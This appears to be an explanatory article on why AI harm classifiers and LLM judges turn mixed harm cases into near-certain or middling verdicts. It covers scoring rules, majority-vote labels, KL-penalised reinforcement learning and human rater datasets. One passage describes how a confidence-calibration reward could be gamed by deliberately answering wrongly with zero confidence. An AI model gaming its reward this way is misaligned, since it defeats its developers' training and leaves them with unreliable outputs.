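# Why AI judges push mixed harm cases toward approve or block

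## What a graded harm verdict is and how it can be lost

Online platforms and AI companies use AI systems to decide whether a message, request or action is harmful enough to stop. Some of these systems are harm classifiers, or guard models, which developers train to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, sometimes with levels in between. Others are LLM judges, which are general language models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, prompted with written instructions to rate or rule on a text, an act or another model's output. An operator can change a judge's standards by rewriting the prompt, whereas a classifier's standards come mostly from its training.

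Much of what these systems check is easy to judge, such as a request for a soup recipe or a credible death threat. Mixed cases are harder because they involve both a real harm and mitigating circumstances, which are facts such as provocation, accident or a good purpose that lessen blame or harm without removing it. A graded verdict can reflect both, either through a middle label ("warn", "moderate", "controversial") or through a score between the ends of the scale. In some studies, AI systems answer mixed cases with a near-certain yes or no. In others, their answers cluster near the middle of the scale.

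In an invented case, one user of a messaging platform harasses another for months. The target finally writes back with a vicious insult, and an automated system checks that reply. Ten human raters read the whole exchange and judge the reply. Three choose "allow", three choose "warn" and four choose "block".

### From the case to the action

The system first receives an input, which may be the insulting reply alone or the reply together with the months of messages before it. If the platform passes on only the reply, the system has no record of the provocation. A harm classifier then computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how probable it is that the text is unsafe. An LLM judge instead writes a word or a rating, and developers with access to the model's internals can also see the probability of each possible answer. The operator compares the score with a threshold, and the platform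 blocks the message if the score is higher.

Suppose the reply scores 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5 the platform blocks it, and with a threshold of 0.7 the reply goes through. A single threshold allows only two actions, however finely graded the score, so an operator who wants a middle action can set two thresholds, say 0.3 and 0.7, and attach a warning to any reply that scores between them. If the reply instead scores 0.98, all three settings block it, and the operator has lost most of the ability to tune the system.

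Human votes are narrowed in a similar way when they are turned into training data. Developers often want a hard label, which is a single answer per case, and that answer depends on how they count the votes.

| Way of counting the ten votes | Result |
|---|---|
| Most votes | block (4 of 10) |
| Middle vote when ranked by severity | warn |
| Average, with allow = 0, warn = 1, block = 2 | 1.1, close to warn |
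| Yes or no: does the reply call for any action? | yes, 7 to 3 |
| Yes or no: should the platform block it? | no, 6 to 4 |

All of these counts are correct, but the two yes-or-no questions give opposite impressions of the same ten people. The three who chose "warn" are counted as favoring action in one question and as opposing blocking in the other. A soft label avoids having to choose one of these counts by using the shares themselves (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) as the training target.

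### Four things a middle verdict can mean

If all ten raters had chosen "warn", the middle verdict would express moderate severity, with no doubt among the raters. The reply would be harmful enough for a warning but not for a block.

If five raters had chosen "allow" and five "block", the average would be the same, but it would reflect only disagreement, since none of the ten would want a warning. The 3–3–4 split reflects both disagreement and some support for a warning, since three raters want one and the other seven are divided between "allow" and "block".

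A middle score can also come from an unsure model. A score near 0.5 is reasonable when the model receives only the insult, and the earlier messages might make the verdict clear. More information reduces this kind of uncertainty, but not necessarily disagreement among raters who have all read everything.

The verdict can also depend on the platform's policy. One platform may exempt replies to a harasser from its rules on insults, while another may ban personal insults even in reply to a harasser. The answer is clear under either policy, so only a system that doesn't have the policy has reason to give a middle score.

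A score of 0.5 alone could reflect any of the four, but each calls for a different response: a warning, a policy decision about whose view should count, a look at the earlier messages, or a copy of the rules. A near-certain score on a mixed case is also not necessarily an error, because a two-way classifier's score is the probability that the text is unsafe rather than a measure of how bad it is. If the policy counts only serious harm as unsafe, a perfectly accurate classifier would score a mildly harmful reply close to 0.

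### Four failures that share the name "collapse"

People use the word "collapse" for at least four failures, and a system can have one without the others.

In one, the system never chooses the middle label. For the harassment reply, a model might give probabilities of 0.3 for allow, 0.3 for warn and 0.4 for block, exactly matching the raters. Software normally reports the label with the highest probability, so the output would be "block". If this happens in every similar case, "warn" disappears from the results even though the probabilities still match the raters'. Changing the reporting rule may be enough to fix this.

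Scores can also be polarised, meaning that almost all the predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, the model might give "block" a probability of 0.98 when four in ten raters chose it. Common training objectives can push scores towards the extremes in this way. Scores can be polarised even when the label is in the middle of the scale. If a judge gives "warn" a probability of 0.98, that score doesn't reflect that seven raters disagreed.

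A system may also fail to respond to mitigating facts. A tester can check by deleting the months of harassment, leaving the insult unchanged, and running the case again. If the score is 0.60 both times, the provocation made no difference, even though 0.60 may look moderate. The tester also needs to know the policy, because an unchanged score is correct on the platform that bans insults regardless of the history.

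The remaining failure happens before training. When developers reduce each case to its most popular answer, the harassment reply enters the training file as "block", just like a death threat on which all ten raters agreed, and the disagreement is lost. A model may recover some of it if similar replies happen to carry different hard labels elsewhere in the file, but that is luck. Researchers who want to check for this failure need the individual votes, because the finished model's behaviour alone cannot show whether intermediate verdicts were lost in the data or in training.

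Central tendency is the opposite pattern, in which a rater, human or machine, avoids the ends of the scale. A judge with this habit would give the harassment reply a reasonable "warn", but would also give "warn" to the death threat and to a friendly joke. Mixed cases alone can't distinguish central tendency from good judgement, so a fair test also includes clear cases at both ends of the scale.

### Where the demand for weighing comes from

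AI companies have said publicly that they expect their models to weigh harms against other things. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and behaviour it trains them towards. In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but objects that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated or follow them too rigidly. It keeps absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for a few high-stakes behaviours such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Elsewhere it wants models to use nuanced reasoning in "weighing the values at stake when avoiding harm".

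OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as regrouping the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions; a separate value, care, includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

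OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the October revision, describes decision rubrics for cases between firm limits and free choice. These rubrics list considerations for a model to balance "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". The rubric on side effects, for instance, favours actions that are reversible and proportionate to the goal, and balances this against finishing the task quickly and well. In another example from the post, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response simply writes the plan, while the disapproved one opens with ethical questions. A model can therefore take a harm into account and still be right, by its developer's standards, to give a plain yes instead of a graded verdict.

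The October text also allows something like a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Under that passage, the model can raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. The person answering a harasser is in a similar position. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. If the complaint is right, those examples give a model no practice at reaching verdicts between approve and block.

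These documents are only indirectly relevant to harm classifiers. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI treats monitoring and policy enforcement as layers outside the Model Spec. The documents are more relevant to LLM judges, because Claude acts as a judge when it uses the constitution to rank possible responses for training. Both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short of the published text.

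### The measures

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the messages that a well-calibrated classifier scores at 0.7, about 70% turn out to be harmful. (The word also covers adjusting scores after training to improve that match.) Expected calibration error, or ECE, sums up the mismatch in one number. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

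ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

If a classifier scores 100 messages at 0.9 and 70 of them are harmful, its ECE on those messages is 0.20. The best possible ECE is zero, but a classifier can reach it without distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones. For example, if 30% of messages are harmful, a classifier that scores every message at 0.3 has an ECE of zero.

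The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If a classifier gives a message a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the squared error is 0.01 if the message is harmful and 0.81 if it is not. The score gets worse when a classifier misstates its confidence and, unlike ECE, also when it fails to separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

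Both measures depend heavily on what counts as the truth. Suppose one model gives "block" a probability of 0.4 on the harassment reply and another gives it 0.98. Scored against the ten separate votes, the first model does better, with a Brier score of 0.24 to the second's 0.58. Scored against only the most popular answer, the second does better, with 0.0004 to the first's 0.36. So when a study reports good calibration against hard labels, its model may predict the winning vote very well but the spread of opinion very badly.

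Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance. Two raters who both allow nearly everything will agree most of the time without sharing any view of the hard cases, and kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters after correcting for chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. With 80% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.6. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. If two raters each flag 50 out of 1,000 messages and have only 5 flagged messages in common, they agree on 91% of all messages, but kappa is about 0.05.

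Krippendorff's alpha is instead based on disagreement, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, so 30% observed against 60% expected gives 0.5. It works with any number of raters, even when some votes are missing. It can also account for order, counting "allow" against "block" as a larger disagreement than "allow" against "warn". Weighted versions of kappa do the same for pairs of raters. An unordered measure treats every disagreement alike, so it is poorly suited to studying the middle of a scale.

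Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a measure for operators. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The analyst picks a tolerable false-positive rate, sets the threshold to match, and reports the recall there. Given 1,000 harmless messages and 200 harmful ones, a threshold that flags 10 of the harmless and 150 of the harmful yields a recall of 75% at a 1% false-positive rate. This figure depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect polarisation. An engineer could push every score towards 0 or 1, keeping the order, and the recall would stay at 75%. The measure also requires a correct yes-or-no answer for every case. If the harassment reply is counted as "block" because that answer had the most votes, the result depends on a single rater, because "warn" would have won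 if one of the four who chose "block" had chosen "warn" instead.

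## How training objectives favour extreme or middle verdicts

A training objective is the formula that scores a model's answers during training. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to improve that score, so the model learns to give the answers that score best. In the invented harassment case, three of the ten raters chose "allow", three chose "warn" and four chose "block". Depending on the formula, the best-scoring answer is "block", "warn" or a report of the split itself.

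### A single answer

Code the verdicts as 0, 1 and 2 in order of severity. Suppose the model must give one verdict, and the software compares it with the vote of one rater drawn at random. Exact-match scoring gives a point if the two agree and nothing otherwise. Absolute error charges the distance between them, so "allow" costs 2 when the rater chose "block", and "warn" costs 1. Squared error charges the square of the distance, which is 4 and 1 in the same two situations. The averages over the ten raters are:

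| Model's answer | Exact match (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow (0) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| warn (1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| block (2) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

"Block" scores best on exact match because it is the most common vote (the mode). "Warn" scores best on absolute error because it is the median: a model that moved its answer from 1 towards 2 would get closer to four raters and further from six. Squared error is lowest at the raters' mean, 1.1, where its slope, the sum of share × 2 × (answer − vote), is zero. The average squared error there is 0.69, and a model restricted to whole levels would round to "warn".

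Squared error can also favour a middle verdict that no rater chose. If five raters choose "allow" and five choose "block", the average squared error is 1 for "warn" and 2 for either "allow" or "block". The average absolute error is 1 for all three verdicts, and exact-match scoring gives "warn" no points.

The same thing happens when the model is uncertain because it lacks information. Suppose a message is either a credible threat or a joke between friends, and anyone who knew the senders could tell which. A model that sees only the text estimates a 70% chance that it is a threat. Exact match and absolute error both favour "block", but squared error favours 1.4, which rounds to "warn". Under squared error, a model that couldn't tell any of its cases apart would do best by always giving the average severity, so a lack of information is enough to keep a judge's ratings away from the ends of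 the scale.

Scoring answers with a measure that doesn't match the question can badly mislead evaluators. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price. One knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean, while another always answered 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant answer had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), although its squared error was much worse. When the informed forecaster reported the median instead, its absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number should either disclose the scoring formula or specify which feature of the distribution they want. A prompt that asks an LLM judge to "rate the severity from 0 to 2" provides neither the formula nor the feature.

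### Reporting the split

A model that can report probabilities doesn't have to choose between the mode, the median and the mean. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper and widely used. The log score penalises a forecast by −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the correct answer.

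For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. With three verdicts, the penalty adds up the squared gaps for all three, and its average over the ten raters is:

average penalty = Σ (reported probability − share)² + Σ share × (1 − share)

The second sum is 0.66 here, and the model can't change it. The first sum is zero only when the report equals the shares. For the log score, the model has to minimise −Σ share × ln(p) with probabilities that add up to 1. At the minimum, share ÷ p is the same for every verdict, so p again equals the share.

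Exact-match scoring behaves differently, and the details depend on how the model turns its probabilities into an answer:

| Scoring rule | Report of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Report of 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Log penalty | 1.09 | 2.77 |
| Brier penalty | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| Exact-match reward, model gives its most probable verdict | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Exact-match reward, model draws a verdict at random from its report | 0.34 | 0.40 |

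If the model always gives its most probable verdict, exact match is proper but not strictly proper. Near-certain probabilities can score the same as honest ones, so the score does not keep the probabilities accurate. If the model draws its verdict at random, as language models often do, its expected reward is the probability it gave to the rater's answer. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and classify it as improper, because it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the most likely outcome. In the harassment case, a model gains by raising that probability from 0.4 to 0.98.

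The two strictly proper rules also differ in how they treat false certainty. The three-verdict Brier penalty can never exceed 2, whereas the log penalty has no upper limit. A model that gave "allow" a probability of 0.001 would receive a log penalty of 6.9 each time a rater chose it. Neither rule reduces the penalty for a near miss. Suppose a rater chose "block" and two models each gave it 0.4, but one put the remaining 0.6 on "warn" and the other put it on "allow". Both have a Brier penalty of 0.72. The ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery also review, adds the squared errors at each cut along the scale ("any action at all?" and "block?"). It gives the first model a penalty of 0.36 and the second 0.72. This score is also proper, so it accounts for the order of the verdicts without moving the model's probabilities away from the raters' shares.

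*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes these rules as a general approach to estimating probability distributions. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train small models that sort legal documents, wherever the labels are known. The design accepts a whole distribution as the training target, so it could use a split of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 unchanged. But a proper rule only rewards an honest forecast of the labels in the training file, and those labels may no longer record the split.

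### What majority voting does to a 60% opinion

If 60% of all potential raters would block a message, and a developer asks five of them at random and keeps the majority answer, the label will be "block" about 68% of the time. With twenty-five raters, that rises to about 85%. If only 40% would block the message, the chance of a "block" label is about 32% with five raters and 15% with twenty-five.

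A classifier trained on such labels with a strictly proper rule should therefore learn to report 0.68 or 0.85. Those figures are accurate probabilities for the label, but they misstate public opinion. The distortion grows as a developer pays for more raters, because a larger panel makes the majority answer more predictable.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a simplified model in which all raters apply the same linear rule with some random noise. A classifier trained on every individual vote recovers the true probabilities. One trained on majority votes becomes roughly calibrated to the chance that the majority is right, and its weights grow with the square root of the number of raters. The example above follows the same pattern. With five times as many raters, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise from 0.77 (68%) to about 1.70 (85%). That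 is a factor of 2.2, close to the square root of five, which is 2.24.

Cheng and colleagues tested these predictions on two real datasets and a large partly synthetic one. Classifiers trained on majority votes were poorly calibrated and made more errors than those trained on all the votes. In theory, though, developers have a reason to keep using majority votes if the assumed model of how people vote is wrong. Training on all the votes then carries a bias that extra raters can't remove, while the majority-vote classifier continues to find the boundary more precisely as raters are added. Harm raters may well differ in ways that a simple model of voting misses.

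Majority labels can also distort testing, and expected calibration error is as vulnerable to this as the Brier score. Consider a classifier that reports the raters' shares exactly and gives "block" 0.4 on cases like the harassment reply. If "block" is the majority label every time, the measure records a gap of 0.6 between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The classifier can close this gap only by raising 0.4 to 1.

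Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with real votes in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. An imaginary classifier that reported the vote shares exactly had an expected calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an actual language model, had a lower error of 0.14, although it chose the majority answer only 74% of the time. The gap would be smaller on ordinary data, because ChaosNLI consists of pairs that had divided earlier raters, but mixed harm cases divide raters in much the same way. Baan and colleagues propose instead measuring the distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares on each case. They calculate this distance as half the sum of the absolute gaps, so a report of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 on the harassment reply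 is off by 0.58, and the honest report is off by 0.

### Why cross-entropy keeps raising confidence

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is another name for the log penalty. Training with it can produce false certainty, even though the log score is strictly proper, because training uses hard labels and a large model can easily tell its training cases apart.

A two-way classifier computes a number z for each text and converts it into a score, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the cross-entropy penalty with respect to z is the score minus the target. With a soft label of 0.4, the slope is zero when the score reaches 0.4, so training stops changing z there. With a hard label of 1 ("block"), the slope is negative for every finite z, so raising z always lowers the penalty. Hard labels can still produce a score of 0.4 if the training data contains many cases that look identical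 to the model and 40% of them are labelled "block", because the upward and downward pushes on z then cancel at that score.

The cancelling fails when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the model's weights puts every "block" case on one side of the boundary and every other case on the opposite side. Doubling all the weights in a linear classifier then doubles every z and lowers the penalty further. For a correctly classified "block" case, the sequence runs like this:

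| z | Score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The penalty never reaches zero, so no finite set of weights is best. Majority voting makes this worse because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, it tends to make a dataset separable when it wasn't before. If two similar replies get six and seven "block" votes out of ten, the conflict among individual votes holds the scores down, but majority voting labels both replies "block".

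The effect also extends to new cases. A reply with z = 0.5 scores 0.62. If further training multiplies all the weights by four, the same reply has z = 2 and scores 0.88, although the training added no information about that reply. Multiplying the weights does not change the ranking of the cases.

How far this goes depends on when training stops. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that a linear classifier's weights grow without limit on separable data, but only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. To double the weights, a developer has to square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A penalty on large weights also stops the growth.

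Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a 110-layer image classifier was far more confident than accurate, while a much older 5-layer design was well calibrated. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, and when they weakened the penalty on large weights. They explain that a network which already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still reduce cross-entropy by becoming more confident, though they don't claim to have proved the cause. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have had good reason to keep training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also covers later networks that are underconfident.

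### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for change

Many language models go through reinforcement learning after their initial training. A program or another model assigns a reward to each answer, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If an answer earns 1 for matching a randomly chosen rater and 0 otherwise, the average reward in the harassment case is 0.3 for "allow", 0.3 for "warn" and 0.4 for "block". A model that maximises only this reward should always answer "block". Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this result distribution collapse and consider it unavoidable under plain reward maximisation.

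Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. Write q0(y) for the starting probability of verdict y, q(y) for the new probability, r(y) for the average reward and b for the strength of the penalty. The objective becomes:

Σ q(y) × r(y) − b × Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) ÷ q0(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model hasn't changed. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution step by step. Adding a little probability to verdict y changes the objective at a rate of r(y) − b × (ln(q(y) ÷ q0(y)) + 1). At the optimum this rate must be the same for all verdicts, because otherwise the model could gain by moving probability from one to another. So ln(q(y) ÷ q0(y)) equals r(y) ÷ b plus a constant, and therefore:

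q(y) is proportional to q0(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ b)

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own. Korbak and Perez interpret it as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

"Block" has a lead of only 0.1 over the other verdicts, but the formula divides that lead by b before exponentiating it. At b = 0.05 the factor is e², or about 7.4, and at b = 0.02 it is e⁵, or about 148. The table gives the final probability of "block" for a model that starts with equal probabilities of 0.33 and for one that starts at the raters' shares:

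| Penalty strength b | Start at 0.33 each | Start at 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With equal starting probabilities and a strong penalty, the model ends up less decided than the raters. A weak penalty turns a 40% plurality into near-certainty. An intermediate penalty, with b at about 0.35, happens to reproduce the 40% if the starting probabilities are equal, but a case with a different split would need a different b.

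The choice of reward matters as much as b. If the developer rewards agreement with the majority label instead of with a random rater's label, "block" gets a reward of 1 and the other verdicts get 0. This lead is ten times as large as under the random-rater reward, so the model's probability of "block" reaches 0.99 at b = 0.2. If the reward is minus the absolute error, "warn" has the highest expected reward, and at b = 0.05 a model with equal starting probabilities gives it a probability of about 0.98. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a judge that puts nearly all its probability on the middle label.

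Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, in the sense that every answer that starts with some probability keeps some. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Both claims are consistent with the formula. At b = 0.02, a model that starts at the raters' shares still gives "allow" and "warn" about 0.5% each. This satisfies the proof, but an operator couldn't tell from it that six raters in ten didn't want a block. The second paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the harassment case, they would be 0.3,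 0.3 and 0.4.

### Preference collapse

The most common form of reinforcement learning for chatbots uses human comparisons. Raters choose one response from each pair, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains on the predicted rewards. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), examines how this affects minority opinions. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. Without a penalty, the best policy is to always give the first response. They call it preference collapse when, in extreme cases, the trained model practically ignores the minority.

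Their reward is on a different scale from an exact match. The standard reward model assumes that people choose a response in proportion to exp(reward), so the reward is the logarithm of the share, up to a constant. Putting this into the formula above gives:

q(y) is proportional to q0(y) × share(y)^(1 ÷ b)

At b = 1, a model that starts with equal probabilities ends at the raters' shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. At b = 0.1, each share is raised to the tenth power, and "block" rises from 0.4 to 0.90. The starting model matters even at b = 1. If it already matches the raters, training counts their preferences twice and moves "block" to 0.47. If it starts with "block" at 0.98, the probability stays above 0.98 even though the raters were divided. Xiao and colleagues therefore attribute the bias to the penalty, which ties the result to a starting model that nobody has aligned with human preferences.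 The bias remains even if the reward model captures those preferences perfectly.

In tests on two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting models' relative probabilities for pairs of randomly generated responses were very often close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. The cause is uncertain, but it may be length. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one. One-word verdicts such as "warn" and "block" would mostly avoid this effect, so the finding may not apply to judges that answer with a label alone.

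As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for the entropy, or variety, of the model's answers, and prove that the optimum then matches the reward model's preferences. On free text, the plain version made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural sentences. A modified version that treats very improbable responses separately reduced the mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. They add that a penalty based on equal starting probabilities is impractical for free text, which has too many possible responses, but might suit small sets of answers. It might therefore suit a judge that chooses among three verdicts.

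### Paying for honest confidence

A developer can also ask the model for a verdict together with a stated confidence, and reward both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier penalty on the confidence. If a verdict has probability p of matching the rater, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then:

p − p × (1 − p) = p²

"Block" at 40% confidence earns 0.16, and "warn" at 30% earns 0.09. The model still earns the most by answering "block", so the middle label remains unused. But the stated confidence now reflects the disagreement, which an exact-match reward would have left out.

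If correctness carries too little weight relative to the Brier penalty, a model could score best by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which avoids the penalty. With equal weights this scores 0, which is worse than the 0.16 for "block". But if correctness were worth only half a point, "block" would score 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, and the deliberately wrong answer would score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out which combinations are safe from this gaming. It also notes that earlier experiments with exploitable rewards produced no concrete evidence of gaming on practical datasets.

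### Counting the same evidence twice

False certainty can also come from the way a model combines clues. Suppose harmful and harmless messages are equally common, and a certain insult is three times as likely to appear in a harmful message as in a harmless one. Seeing the insult raises the odds of harm from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. Suppose the model also receives an alert from a keyword filter and a rating from a toxicity tool, both triggered by the same insult. If it treats the three signals as independent, it multiplies the odds by three for each one and reaches 27:1, a probability of about 0.96. The correct probability is still 0.75, because the alert and the rating add no information beyond the insult itself.

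Mitigating circumstances in particular lose influence when a system counts the same evidence of harm several times. If an insult triples the odds of harm and the months of harassment that provoked it divide them by three, counting each once leaves a probability of 0.5. If the insult counts three times and the provocation once, the odds are 9:1 and the probability is 0.9. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) describes how emphasis on redundant information reduces the influence of everything else in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that assumes its clues are independent within each class. The error can also push the verdict towards "allow" if the system receives the same excuse in several forms.

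Modern classifiers are less prone than naive Bayes to double-counting evidence because they learn all their weights together. If two signals always appear together in the training data, training can divide the weight between them. Double-counting returns when signals that varied separately in training duplicate each other in use. An operator can create the same problem by polling five copies of one LLM judge and treating their agreement as five independent opinions.

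### Why theory can't settle the matter

Several of these effects may act on a single system. Its language model first learned to predict human text with the log penalty, which favours honest probabilities. Developers may then have fine-tuned it on majority labels, applied reinforcement learning and prompted it for a rating on a numerical scale. The net result depends on factors such as the penalty strength, the number of raters per case and when training stopped.

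The proofs also rely on ideal conditions. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum. Soudry and colleagues prove their result for linear classifiers, and Cheng and colleagues assume that raters share a linear rule. Large language models meet these conditions only loosely, if at all.

An observer also can't infer the cause from the output alone. A score of 0.98 for "block" on the harassment reply could come from a weak KL penalty, from long training on majority labels, or from one insult counted four times. A steady "warn" could reflect the raters' median, a squared-error objective, or a model that can't tell its cases apart. All of these are possible in theory, but it would take measurement to find out which effect dominates in the systems that platforms use.

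## What human raters do with mixed cases

A model can learn intermediate verdicts from human raters only if raters give them and developers keep them. Several research groups have published details of the individual ratings behind their harm datasets, so readers can check both conditions.

### Raters on deliberately difficult prompts

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety), a dataset of difficult chatbot requests. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix, a large public collection for training harm classifiers, ran them on the rest, and kept prompts with an average predicted harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were marked "adversarial" in WildGuardMix, roughly meaning that the wording disguises the request, for instance as fiction.

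Six university students read the prompts, wrote a sentence on what each user wanted, and chose one of four labels: Completely Safe, Uncertain Safe, Uncertain Harmful or Completely Harmful. The two middle labels record the rater's doubt rather than the severity of the harm. For example, a request for an insult about someone's hairy back received Completely Harmful because the rater was sure it was harmful, even though the harm is minor. A request for a comedy sketch about refugees, presented as research on humour, received Uncertain Harmful.

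More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts, which gives 945 pairs of ratings. Both raters chose Completely Harmful in 23.9% of the pairs and Completely Safe in 15.6%. So about 40% of pairs agreed on an end of the scale, although the classifiers had been unsure about every one of these prompts. A classifier's doubt is an imperfect guide to human doubt. (Prompts with many raters dominate these figures, since six raters make 15 pairs and two make only one.)

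When raters disagreed, they mostly chose neighbouring labels, which Ferrao and colleagues take as support for merging the four labels into two for training. But Uncertain Safe and Uncertain Harmful are also neighbours, and the merger puts them in opposite classes. Kappa after the merger was 0.55. If the two classes were equally common, that would mean about 22% of pairs of ratings still disagreed on whether a case was safe or harmful.

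The students' merged labels also differed from the original WildGuardMix labels on 27.5% of prompts. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on each set of labels, keeping everything else fixed. The students' labels raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on harmful prompts, from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of the user's intent raised it to 0.822. The gain from relabelling is small. Both sets had only two classes, so the experiment can't show whether keeping all four would help. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that future work should look for training objectives that preserve the graded uncertainty.

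### Where people disagree most

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The bottom of the scale was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the top was a question about how to traffic children. A language model had written the prompts at eleven intended levels of harm, and 64% of those selected came from the three middle levels. People disagreed most about prompts at middle to fairly high levels. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, which combines an apparently scholarly purpose with an obvious risk.

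Some of this pattern follows from the limits of the rating scale. If the average rating is 5, the standard deviation can't exceed about 22 points, whereas an average of 50 allows up to 50. But an average is also in the middle when all raters give middle ratings, so the wide spread shows that many middle averages in this dataset come from divided raters rather than a shared judgement of moderate harm.

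DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, has even more ratings. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In DICES, 990 conversations have 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India. Another 350 have ratings from 123 Americans, of whom 104 remained after the researchers removed careless raters.

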